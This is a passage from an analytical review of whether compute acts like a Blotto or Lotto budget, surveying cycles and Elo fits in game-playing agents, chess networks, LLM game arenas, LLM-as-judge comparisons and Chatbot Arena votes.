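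The tournament points fit this explanation. Dagaev and colleagues estimated that human entries with five strong states scored 34 to 44 points more than near-even entries, while entries with eight strong states scored about the same as near-even ones in all three tournaments. Judging by their size, these points seem to be the prize points awarded to the top 100 places in each tournament, not match wins. The reversal in the table is therefore in states won, and entries with five strong states still did best in the prize standings.

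The nine-state game also has a cycle like the one on Facebook, although the tournament paper doesn't look for any. This example is a new calculation that assumes players assign their piles to the states at random. The division (18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 3, 3, 2, 2) always beats the even split by five states to four, and the even split always beats (20, 20, 20, 20, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4) by the same score. But the division with four 20s beats the one with five 18s in 125 of 126 arrangements, because its 20s always win four states and at least one of its 4s almost always meets a smaller pile. The cycle helps explain why human entries with four strong states did worse after the models added many near-even opponents.

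### Small models above larger ones

Dagaev and colleagues also ranked the 26 models by the average number of points their entries scored in the third tournament. Seven models scored above 206.5, the average for all entries, human and model. The table shows the top five models and the other Qwen3 models whose names include their total size in billions of parameters.

| Position | Model | Average points | Entries |
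|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294.1 | 9 |
| 2 | Grok 4 | 290.5 | 9 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 276.9 | 10 |
| 4 | o3 | 267.5 | 8 |
| 5 | Qwen3-Max | 237.8 | 8 |
| 10 | Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 183.8 | 8 |
| 14 | Qwen3-8B | 169.2 | 10 |
| 17 | Qwen3-14B | 147.2 | 6 |
| 21 | Qwen3-Next-80B (thinking version) | 110.9 | 7 |
| 24 | Qwen3-32B | 78.6 | 8 |

The three smallest Qwen3 models in the table finished in reverse order of size, although larger models use more compute per token. A cycle isn't needed to explain this result, even though it looks like the kind of upset the Blotto argument predicts. Each score is an average over the same large field, and the smaller models' entries had higher averages. Elo would rank the individual entries in order of their points, as it would after any round robin.

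The ranking is also noisy. Each of these models had only six to ten entries, and one well-chosen division can considerably raise an average over so few. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model finished 11th based on a single valid entry, four places above the 405-billion-parameter version. When a model produced invalid answers, the organisers filled the gaps with entries from randomly chosen models, which is why the entry counts differ. Overall, smaller and older models with openly available weights tended to finish lower.

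### More soldiers or better choices

In the Facebook game, the training experiments and the language-model tournaments, all players had the same number of soldiers. More compute could help an agent divide its soldiers better, but it couldn't give the agent more soldiers. If compute generally works this way, it is closer to skill than to a Lotto budget, and the theorems about unequal budgets don't apply directly.

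The Blotto studies also don't fit Elo ratings to agents with different amounts of compute, so they don't measure how compute affects ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues tried many training budgets but compared the methods at equal budgets and didn't match agents with more training against agents with less. The language-model tournaments included models of very different sizes, but the results don't show how many tokens each model used.

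If the player in the Facebook cycle who divides troops evenly had 155 instead of 100, they would put 31 on each battlefield. They would still beat (10, 10, 35, 35, 10) every time and lose every time to (1, 32, 33, 1, 33), whose three large piles are all bigger than 31. None of the win rates would change, so in a round robin among the three, Elo would still rate the player with 55% more troops below one with 100. The player with 155 could avoid this by using the equilibrium strategy for these budgets, which guarantees an average of 68% of the battlefields against either opponent.

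## Tournaments in which agents had different amounts of compute

Some researchers have given game-playing agents different amounts of compute and had them play one another. If compute were a Lotto budget, an agent with twice as much would win about 75% of the time in the two-player game, and agents that allocated their compute differently could sometimes beat agents that had more.

### Training compute in board games

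In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained agents to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The agents learned by AlphaZero, in which a neural network plays against itself while a tree search improves its moves. About 200 training runs covered boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots and had each play 1,024 games against every other, half with each colour.

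The Elo rating of the best agent at each level of training compute rises by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the agent plays perfectly. Jones summarizes this as needing twice the opponent's compute to win two-thirds of games, although the slope implies a 70% win rate with twice the compute.

Compute used during a match can replace compute used in training. Jones varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move and found that each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent search about a fifteenth as many positions and keep the same Elo rating. This suggests that both kinds of compute contribute to a single underlying strength and can be traded for each other at a steady rate.

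Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate. They rated pools of 1,326 and 714 AlphaZero agents, all of which searched 300 steps per move. Their formula for the chance that agent *i* beats agent *j* uses the two training budgets $C_i$ and $C_j$:

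$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}.$$

In both games $\alpha$ was 0.55, so a tenfold increase in compute is worth 220 Elo points, and an agent with double its opponent's compute has a 59% chance of winning. Neumann and Gros estimated $\alpha$ at about 1.3 for Jones's Hex results and could not explain the difference. It may come from the choice of game, or from Jones varying the depth of the networks as well as their width. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds agents for Oware and checkers, where strength also scales as a power of network size over at least part of the range.

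These slopes describe the best agent at each budget. Many other agents used more compute and did worse, in some cases because a small network kept training long after it had stopped improving much.

Neumann and Gros also checked whether the ratings depended on the pool, since agents that all learned the same way might share the same habits. They re-rated the Connect Four agents using only their games against versions of a program that solves the game, each weakened by a different amount of randomness. Strength rose with network size at almost the same rate as before. This is good evidence that the pool didn't produce the trend, though the rankings of individual agents could still have changed.

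### Comparing the curves with Lotto

Jones noticed that the two-thirds figure matches a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws $n$ numbers and the other draws $m$, each of the $n+m$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability $n/(n+m)$. *When Agents Slow Down* proves the same result for an AI system that attempts a task several times and keeps its best attempt, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds exactly 400 Elo points.

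This is also the formula for the lottery version of the Blotto experiment, which Elo fits perfectly. The next table compares the formula with two-player Lotto and the measured slopes.

| Compute ratio | Two-player Lotto | Best of several attempts | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 75% | 66.7% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| 4:1 | 87.5% | 80% | 85.0% | 68.2% |
| 10:1 | 95% | 90.9% | 94.7% | 78.0% |
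| 100:1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 92.6% |

Hex's figure is below Lotto's at 2:1 but almost matches it at 10:1. The figures for Connect Four and Pentago are far below Lotto's at every ratio. These lower figures could still fit Lotto if the budget grew more slowly than compute. If the budget were proportional to compute to the power 0.76, two-player Lotto would give 70% at 2:1, as Hex does. With a power of 0.3, it would give 59%, as Connect Four and Pentago do. The table is therefore evidence against compute being the budget itself, but it doesn't rule out a budget that grows with compute at a diminishing rate.

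A straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute doesn't distinguish the models either, because players at successive doublings of budget also get almost evenly spaced ratings in two-player Lotto. With budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in a round robin, the three gaps are about 174, 171 and 174 points. Telling the models apart would require raw win rates at several budget ratios. Jones has released the data and trained models, and 1,024 games per pair should be enough.

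The population version of Lotto does much worse. In a pool with equal numbers of agents at each doubling of compute, it predicts that most groups beat the group below them every time. But compute did not separate the Connect Four agents into such tiers, and an agent with a hundred times its opponent's training compute is still expected to lose about one game in 14.

### Search depth and the spinning top

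The scaling studies fit Elo ratings, which can't show cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) looked for cycles directly in large pools of agents. They controlled the agents' strength mainly through how much compute the agents used during matches.

Their method, Nash clustering, works on the win matrix:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium among all the strategies in the pool. The strategies that it plays with positive probability form the top cluster. If there are several equilibria, use the one with the most even mixture.
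2. Remove those strategies and find the equilibrium among the rest. Its strategies form the second cluster.
3. Repeat until no strategies remain.

The method recovers the two tiers when applied to Low, Middle, High and Top. Top beats everyone, so it forms the first cluster alone. The equilibrium among the other three gives Low a probability of one fifth, Middle three fifths and High one fifth, so all three belong to the second cluster.

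Clusters are usually looser than tiers, because a single member of a higher cluster may still lose to a member of a lower one. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the higher cluster at least breaks even against the lower one when both sides choose the best mixture of their members. In a pool with no cycles or ties, every cluster has one member, so large clusters are a sign of cycles.

The researchers built the pools from two standard search algorithms. One looked ahead by zero to nine moves, and if its search didn't reach the end of the game, it either played at random or treated the position as even. The other ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games before each move. Some agents searched for ways to lose, so that the pools would include very bad players. Running each setting with 50 random seeds produced 2,000 strategies, and removing duplicates left about 1,000 per game. Each pair played twice,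 with each agent going first once.

The games included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Hex and Go on tiny boards. The researchers also analysed results from 900 agents trained for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top and bottom, so a plot with strength on the vertical axis looks like a spinning top. Agents can reach middling strength in many ways, each with its own weaknesses, but there are few ways to play very well or to lose to everyone.

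In Blotto with ten soldiers and five battlefields, however, the clusters kept growing as strategies got stronger. Because the battlefields are interchangeable, a good player must mix over every order of the same piles, so all those orders end up in the equilibrium. Czarnecki and colleagues contrast this with games that people play for fun, in which players nearly always make moves in sequence. If AI contests resemble those games, Blotto wrongly suggests that cycles are most common among the strongest agents, where the spinning top has the fewest.

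The paper also proves that sequential games contain enormous cycles. Two players can use their early moves to signal who they are, then look up in a prearranged table which of them should win. If each can send $n$ bits before the result becomes unavoidable, any pattern of wins among $2^n$ strategies is possible. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible agent would play this way, because it would be losing on purpose half the time. For tic-tac-toe, the paper calculates the cycle length that this argument guarantees when players must search to a given depth. That length falls rapidly as the depth increases.

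It is hard to say how much of the spinning top is due to compute. In the search experiments, agents with the same setting differ only in their random seeds. Deeper search leaves fewer moves to chance, so the agents become more alike, and in a small game they eventually all play perfectly. Agents with different training might keep different styles at the same depth. AlphaStar's pool is closer to that case. Cycles began to appear there when the developers added agents trained to exploit particular opponents.

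An evaluator who rates "search depth 5" averages over many random seeds, and a cycle among individual seeds can disappear in that average. The published profiles plot cluster size against strength, not search depth, so they don't show whether shallow searchers regularly beat deeper ones.

Noise can also produce apparent cycles. When the researchers added random errors to a win matrix generated from Elo ratings, the clusters became much larger. A pool with few games per pair could therefore appear to have many cycles that would disappear with more games.

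In one of the paper's theoretical models, each result is the difference between two players' strengths plus an effect specific to that pairing, so players in the same cluster can differ in strength by at most twice the largest such effect. Given the measured slopes, a pairing effect must exceed about 150 Elo points to overturn a doubling of compute in Hex, but only about 66 in Connect Four. Cycles across budgets should therefore be easier to find in games where compute helps less.

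### One engine or the whole pool

Pairing effects of that size do occur in chess. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) presents a family of chess networks that choose moves without search and compares them with 16 public models. Each model received one rating based only on its games against the engine Stockfish, limited to a nominal strength of 2000, and another from a Bradley-Terry fit to all 64,746 games among the 20 players.

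| Player | Rating from Stockfish games | Rank | Rating from all games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 2021 | 8 | 1972 | 11 |
| ChessLFM with search | 2001 | 9 | 1969 | 12 |
| Stockfish (limited) | 2000 | 10 | 2000 | 10 |
| CHSM8, tuned on Magnus Carlsen's games | 1903 | 11 | 2022 | 8 |
| CHSM8, tuned on strong players' games | 1890 | 12 | 2006 | 9 |
| Chess-GPT | 1873 | 13 | 1786 | 15 |
| CHSM8, first version | 1837 | 14 | 1953 | 13 |
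| Maia-2 | 1657 | 19 | 1814 | 14 |

Maia-2 overtook four other models, which each dropped one place. The top seven models and the last-placed model kept their ranks. Matilda, which uses Stockfish to search, came first on both lists.

The changes reflect a cycle, which can be inferred from Badanin's figures. Otter's rating against Stockfish corresponds to a score of 53%, only just better than even. Stockfish scored 64% against the Carlsen model, which scored 61% against Otter. The whole-pool fit rates the Carlsen model 22 points above Stockfish and so predicts a score of 53% for the Carlsen model in their games, 17 percentage points above its actual score. That error is nearly twice the one Elo makes with Low, Middle and High.

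The whole-pool ratings are also limited because the public models never played one another, so the fit compares them only through Stockfish and the three CHSM8 models. If ChessLFM is particularly bad at playing CHSM8 networks, its results against all three lower its rating. A full round robin might rank the models in a third order.

Search still helped the one model that Badanin tested both with and without it. With search, ChessLFM took about 30 times as long per move and gained 314 points against Stockfish, or 374 in the whole-pool fit. Yet the CHSM8 model tuned on strong players' games scored 57.5% against ChessLFM with search over 1,000 games, while using less than a fiftieth of its time per move. An agent that uses less compute can thus reliably beat one of a different design that uses more. QUEEN, a language model that reasons in text, took 35 seconds per move and still rated below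 a small searchless network that took eight milliseconds.

Neither comparison is evidence that the winner divided a budget better, because the networks learned from different data and time per move excludes training compute.

### Language models at different levels of effort

Running one language model at two settings helps isolate the effect of match compute. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) did this with two of the 18 entries in a tournament of puzzle duels. The models take turns writing a puzzle, which is a short program that checks an answer. The proposer scores if its own solution works and the opponent can't find one, but gives the opponent a point if its solution fails. Each duel has 14 rounds, and the model with more points wins.

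| | GPT-5.5, full effort | GPT-5.5, low effort | Claude Opus 4.7, full effort | Claude Opus 4.7, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens (millions) | 10.8 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Elo rating | 1445 | 739 | 1280 | 1045 |
| Opponents' valid puzzles solved | 97.6% | 89.3% | 92.0% | 85.5% |
| Own puzzles that beat the opponent | 38.2% | 9.5% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| Own puzzles with a wrong solution | 9.7% | 66.4% | 4.9% | 17.5% |

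More effort improved both models at everything in the table, though not evenly. Low-effort GPT-5.5 was still the fifth-best solver of the 18, but it got two-thirds of its own puzzles wrong and finished 14th. By contrast, a Lotto player that gains on one battlefield by taking soldiers from another would improve in some rows and get worse in others.

Each ordered pair of models met three times, for 918 duels, so the ratings reflect average success against this pool. Henniger and Poesia have published all the duels, so anyone can compile a full win matrix. But six duels between any two models are too few to establish a cycle with narrow margins. In 17.6% of the ordered pairings, a model both won and lost across the three repetitions.

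Across models, the number of tokens written is a poor guide to strength. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 19.5 million tokens and has a rating of 725, while Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort wrote a sixth as many and has a rating of 1045.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* describes the much larger Kaggle Game Arena, where the results are similar. The rank correlation between tokens per turn and Elo, calculated from the published ratings of 39 models, is −0.17 in chess and +0.25 in checkers, and neither is clearly different from zero. More expensive models do not always rank higher either. In chess, Gemini 3.7 Flash costs about 1.2 cents per turn and GPT-5.5 about 40 cents, but Flash is rated 153 points higher. In checkers, GPT-5.5 is rated 51 points higher than Flash.

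These gaps are between ratings, and the arena's rating tables don't give win rates for individual pairs. The arena also uses a program that cuts the number of games for a pair once the Bradley-Terry fit indicates with high confidence which model is stronger. Pairs with ratings at least 500 points apart therefore used only 15.5% of their allowance of games, compared with 95.6% for pairs within 40 points. The fit uses results against other opponents as well as the pair's own games, so if the pair belongs to a cycle, the program may stop testing it while the fit favours the model that loses head to head.

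The organisers tested this schedule on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had met equally often. Replaying it with 24% of the games changed the order of only about 1% of pairs. In chess, at least, the ranking of that pool depended little on the schedule, whereas strong cycles would have made it depend more. Their simulations with more models can't test for this effect, because the organisers generated the results from a single strength per model.

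*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* also reports ratings against tokens and cost. For each game, it lists the configurations whose ratings no other configuration matches with the same or fewer resources. The list helps a buyer find good value, but errors in the ratings can make it wrong.

*When Agents Slow Down* tests four coding agents over a much wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, on 14 open-ended problems such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. The better solution to the same problem counts as a win, so the agents never play each other. Several agents initially gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is faster than they would have gained from independent attempts. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate when the problems were pooled.

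Each agent's rating still rose throughout, but a fall was unlikely because the method scores the best solution found so far, which extra tokens can't make worse. The order of the four agents differed substantially between types of problem, which is necessary for cycles.

### Dividing a fixed amount of compute

In most of these experiments, spending compute on one skill does not leave less for another. AlphaZero updates the same network after every game, and a search limit per move gives each position its own search budget. The top model in the Game Arena, Gemini 4 Carbon, is also at or near the top in all six skills the organisers measure, from planning to language.

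In another experiment, Neumann and Gros gave each Connect Four agent the same amount of computation per move, so an agent with a larger network had to search fewer positions. Ratings rose with network size, but this trend did not hold among the largest networks. With more computation per move, the trend continued to larger network sizes.

*When Agents Slow Down* reports a similar trade-off. On a shape-packing problem, the researchers divided 100 million tokens among separate sessions and kept the best result. Three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. Under the formula for independent attempts, 264 points equals the gain from multiplying the budget by 4.6, so how an agent divides its tokens can matter more than having several times as many.

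However, both results concern efficiency. Three sessions gave better solutions than one or ten, regardless of the opponent. In Blotto, the best division depends on how the opponent has divided its forces.

Two models in the Game Arena, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resemble Blotto players more closely. Their overall ratings in the first release were almost the same, at 247 and 243. Opus 5 beat Sol in every board game except chess, and used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn in the games it won. Sol won at poker and bargaining, where it used just over twice as many as Opus 5. As in Blotto, each tended to win where it used more tokens. But no common limit made them use fewer tokens in one game to use more in another, and in chess Sol's rating was 442 points higher although the two used about the same number of tokens.

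Whether a common limit would recreate Blotto depends on how sharply extra tokens decide each problem. Consider a new calculation in which two agents have equal token budgets for a set of equally valuable problems. On each one, an agent that spends $x$ beats an agent that spends $z$ with probability $x^\alpha/(x^\alpha+z^\alpha)$, the same formula that Neumann and Gros use for whole games. Suppose that one agent divides its tokens evenly, and let $y$ be the other's spending on a problem as a multiple of that even share. For any $\alpha$ up to 2, the even spender's chance satisfies

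$$\frac{1}{1+y^\alpha} \;\ge\; \frac12 - \frac{\alpha}{4}(y-1).$$

The average of $y$ over all problems is 1, so the right-hand side averages one half. An agent that spends evenly therefore expects to win at least half the problems, however the opponent divides its tokens, and a richer agent can do at least as well by spending evenly. Unlike Blotto, this game has a safe division, which an agent can find without knowing anything about its opponent.

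At the limit of $\alpha = 2$, an agent with twice its opponent's tokens has an 80% chance of winning a problem, and a tenfold increase in tokens is worth 800 Elo points. The slopes for Hex, for Connect Four and Pentago, and for independent attempts are all well below that. GPT-5.5's two settings in *The Token Games* come close, at about 796 points, but that figure is for whole duels of 14 rounds, which magnify a small advantage in each round.

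Above the limit, an agent can gain by abandoning some problems and using more tokens than its opponent on the rest, as a weaker army concentrates its troops in Blotto. This could happen if two agents were so consistent that the one with slightly more tokens nearly always found the better solution.

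## Cycles measured in chatbot leaderboards and game ladders

Most of the tournaments described so far were research experiments, but people usually consult ratings from public language model leaderboards and online game servers. Cycles are harder to find on these leaderboards and servers because many pairs of competitors never meet and the results are noisy.

### Language models as judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied 20 language models from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges each model's answer to an instruction against the answer of one fixed baseline model. The researchers instead compared the models with one another, using two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, each judge compared every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged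 the results.

The researchers counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models were inconsistent, for example when it preferred A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's.

| Strength of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both gaps wide | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Wide gap, then narrow | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Narrow gap, then wide | 3.98% | 22.86% |
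| All three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

Each row covers only one set of three models, but a plot of all the sets showed the same pattern for GPT-4-Turbo, with contradictions most common when the models were about equally strong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradiction rate hardly depended on the gaps in strength and was not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce. The order of the answers changed at least one of its preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

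Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. They found a few cycles when they used a single call with a random order for each comparison. Contradictions on individual instructions therefore mostly cancel out in the averages.

The averages were still not additive. GPT-4-Turbo (now as a competitor) won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under Elo, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore win 68% against Opus, but it won 72%. Deviations like this one can change a ranking that uses a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Ranking against one baseline is an extreme match schedule in which every model plays only that baseline, and Hamilton and colleagues proved that such schedules can disagree whenever the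 win matrix isn't additive. Some of the changes in rank may also be due to chance, since models with similar win rates swap places easily.

Rankings from a round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit had a 96.4% rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval. Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Without it, they were 85.4% and 81.4%, so correcting for length raised the correlation more than using a round robin did. The round robin also gave each model 19 opponents instead of one, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

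### Contradictory judges and specialised agents

Cycles can come from a judge contradicting itself as well as from specialisation. Each model gave one fixed answer to each instruction, and both judges read the same answers, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted itself between two and six times as often as GPT-4-Turbo. In a Lotto game, by contrast, the higher number wins, so any referee would record the same cycle.

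Models that specialise in different kinds of prompt can form a cycle even if the judge is consistent. Suppose that a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for poems and a third for proofs. From best to worst, the judge ranks the models A, B, C on code, B, C, A on poems and C, A, B on proofs. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of the prompts. This resembles Blotto, with the kinds of prompt as battlefields.

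Differences between voters can have the same effect. If three equal groups of voters each hold one of those three orders, their votes form the same cycle, even though every voter is consistent and no model is specialised. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) criticises Arena's use of the Bradley-Terry model for assuming that all votes come from one generic person.

Researchers disagree about whether judges' contradictions are random. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports cycles in up to 6.7% of samples even for state-of-the-art judges and attributes them mainly to random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter condition: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Every language model tested violated this condition on every dataset, by more than independent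 noise around a single ordering could explain. Such a violation need not be a cycle. Whether the contradictions are random matters for ratings because random errors average out over many instructions, while systematic ones can remain.

Cycles are much more common in small samples of closely matched competitors. In *Close and Sort* (2026), language models judged nine groups of competitors with similar ability, and 1,249 of the 3,600 tables of results contained a cycle, with the share ranging from 22% to 41% across groups. These figures aren't comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because each table has more than three competitors and a cycle anywhere in it counts. When the paper's method reduced each table to its main two-dimensional pattern, only 103 of the 1,249 still had a cycle. Most of the cycles therefore depended on the smaller details of the results, where noise has the most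 influence.

### Cycles in human votes

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives an example of a cycle in early Chatbot Arena votes, in which RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat chatglm-6b, chatglm-6b beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy, and gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B. The names include each model's size in billions of parameters, so a 6-billion-parameter model beat one with 13 billion. The cycle could have arisen by chance, although it looks like the cycle between unequal budgets that the Blotto argument needs. Three evenly matched models will appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time, so searching many sets of three is bound to turn up some.

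Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether chance alone could explain the cycles in Arena votes. Removing ties from a public sample of 57,477 votes and keeping only pairs of models with at least 100 votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing split the log-odds of these pairs into a part that ratings can represent and a cyclic remainder, much as Balduzzi and colleagues did for games. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Xing then simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, with the same number of votes for each pair. Noise alone produced an average remainder of 2.5%, and the remainder reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of simulations.

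This is good evidence that the votes aren't additive, but it doesn't show that they contain a cycle. A cyclic remainder appears whenever log-odds fail to add up around a loop, even if the stronger model wins every pairing. No set of three models stood out, and the result weakened to a probability of 6% when ties counted as half a win for each side.

The misfit was also small. After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates that the best ratings lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. This loss would correspond to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in evenly matched pairings, compared with 9.3 for Low, Middle and High.

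Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. For each pair, they compared the log-odds of the direct votes with the log-odds implied by both models' results against shared opponents. The slope between the two would be 1 if the votes were additive, and it was 0.99 for unrelated models.

The slope was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.10 for other models from the same developer. Votes between related models are thus more lopsided than their ratings imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. The direct votes correspond to a lead of about 105 Elo points for the larger model, and the results against other models to a lead of about 73.

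This effect makes rating gaps too small without changing which model is the favourite, so it can't create a cycle. Bakshi and colleagues also tried rating models that can represent cycles, which improved predictions by at most 0.02% overall and did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs that weren't in the training data. Correcting for related models changed each model's rating by at most 8 Elo points on this dataset and didn't change the order of any related pair.

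The larger Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one. As a rough comparison, if parameters were a Lotto budget, the larger model would win 94% of the time in the two-player game, far more than its actual 65%. Voters' varied tastes probably account for some of the difference, but nothing in this example resembles a boundary between tiers.

### What missing pairings hide

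A cycle among three models can be detected only if all three pairs have been compared. Xing's 32 models form 496 pairs, but only 74 had enough votes. If those 74 pairs were distributed at random, only about 16 of the 4,960 possible sets of three models would have results for all three pairs.

Failing to find a cycle is also weak evidence that none exists. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests assume there are no cycles, so they cannot confirm it. Toyoda's test assumes there is a cycle and requires evidence to reject that assumption. For three models with observed win rates of exactly 55% in a consistent order, the test needs about 420 comparisons per pair to rule out a cycle at the 5% level. Xing's pairs averaged about 200 votes each. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, and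 Toyoda leaves sparse and uneven schedules to future work.

### How leaderboards choose pairs

Some leaderboards deliberately don't compare every pair of models. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside two apps, a character chat service and a general assistant. Users see two or three answers and pick the best. The paper's ranking uses 501,003 comparisons among 49 models.

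A new model first plays "placement matches". It meets the model in the middle of the ranking, moves to the upper or lower half depending on the result, and repeats this until it finds an opponent of similar strength or has only a few places left to search. After that, it meets only models whose ratings are within a set distance of its own, and the system favours pairs that have met least often.

This saves votes, since a match between very unequal models has a predictable result. In a simulation of 100 models with ratings from 400 to 1400, a limit of about 150 points recovered the true ratings best. But the simulated results came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they can't show what the rule does when there are cycles.

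Low and High are only 52 points apart in a round robin, so a 150-point limit wouldn't separate them, and favouring the least-played pairs should help keep their schedule even. Placement matches are riskier because a model that is unusually weak against its first opponent starts in the wrong half. It would then win more than expected against the models there, which should gradually raise its rating.

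The size of large rating gaps is less certain, because models far apart in rating are connected only through chains of intermediate opponents. Suppose seven players play two-player Lotto, each with 1.5 times the budget of the one below. Neighbours play each other and are 120 points apart. Players two steps apart don't play each other, though a direct match would imply a gap of 218 points. The chain of matches ranks all seven in the correct order, but it puts the richest player 722 points above the poorest, while a direct match would imply 535.

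Wang and colleagues also fitted a rating method with two numbers per model to their own data and to Chatbot Arena's. Chatbot Arena's data looked more cyclic than theirs, which looked closer to a single-number ranking. They based this comparison on plots of the fitted numbers, where noise as well as cycles can spread the points.

### How easily rankings change

A ranking can also be unstable without any cycle. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, then used the most influential votes to try to change the ranking. The table shows how few changes they needed to replace the top competitor.

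| Dataset | Results | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Three reversed votes out of 57,477 can change the leader only if the top two models are almost tied. The same would happen in an additive pool with a near-tie at the top, so this fragility isn't evidence of cycles. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 13 times as many changes on average when they required the new leader's confidence interval to lie entirely above the old one's. Changes to randomly chosen votes hardly affected the order.

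Removing an influential competitor could reorder much of a ranking. If results were additive and data unlimited, removing one competitor wouldn't change the rating gaps between the others. In a real pool, those gaps might change because the results aren't additive or simply because the remaining ratings rest on less data.

### Cycles in chess and Xiangqi records

Human game records are much larger. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used over one billion games from the servers Lichess and FICS. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, calculated how each band scored against every other, then counted cycles of three bands and applied Nash clustering. Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and fell towards the top and bottom, a shape like the spinning top that Czarnecki and colleagues found among programs. The pattern appeared on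 Lichess in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on FICS in 2019.

These are cycles between rating bands, and each band averages over players with many styles. Neighbouring bands are also so close in strength that chance can reverse a result. If two bands are 20 Elo points apart, the stronger should score 53%, but over 100 games without draws, the weaker would come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

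The method also makes cycles harder to find where games are scarce. When players in two rating bands had not played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score that Elo predicts. Elo's predictions never contain a cycle, so each filled gap makes the table look more transitive. The 1300 to 1700 range, where cycles peaked, also had the most games. The spinning top may be real, since Czarnecki and colleagues found it in complete tables of results, but uneven coverage could produce at least part of it in these records.

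*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found most cycles at middle ratings. It had just over 10,000 human games and also used Elo ratings to estimate results for missing pairings. With 50 rating bands, for example, there would be an average of about eight games per pairing.

Their study also includes a cycle among three versions of one AlphaZero program, saved at different stages of training. The first version beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. (The study's text assigns the 63% to the wrong pair, but only this reading gives the cycle it describes.) In a round robin, Elo's predicted win rates would be off by almost 10 percentage points in every pairing, slightly more than with Low, Middle and High.

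This is the closest example here to a cycle between compute budgets. The versions had different amounts of training, and any cycle among three different budgets must include at least one win for a smaller budget over a larger one. However, Li and colleagues report only that each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games, the 54% result would be less than one standard error above 50%, and the cycle disappears if that result is reversed. Versions from a single training run also share one design and play the same game, so nothing shows that the less trained version won by dividing its compute better.

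### Near equals in rating or in budget

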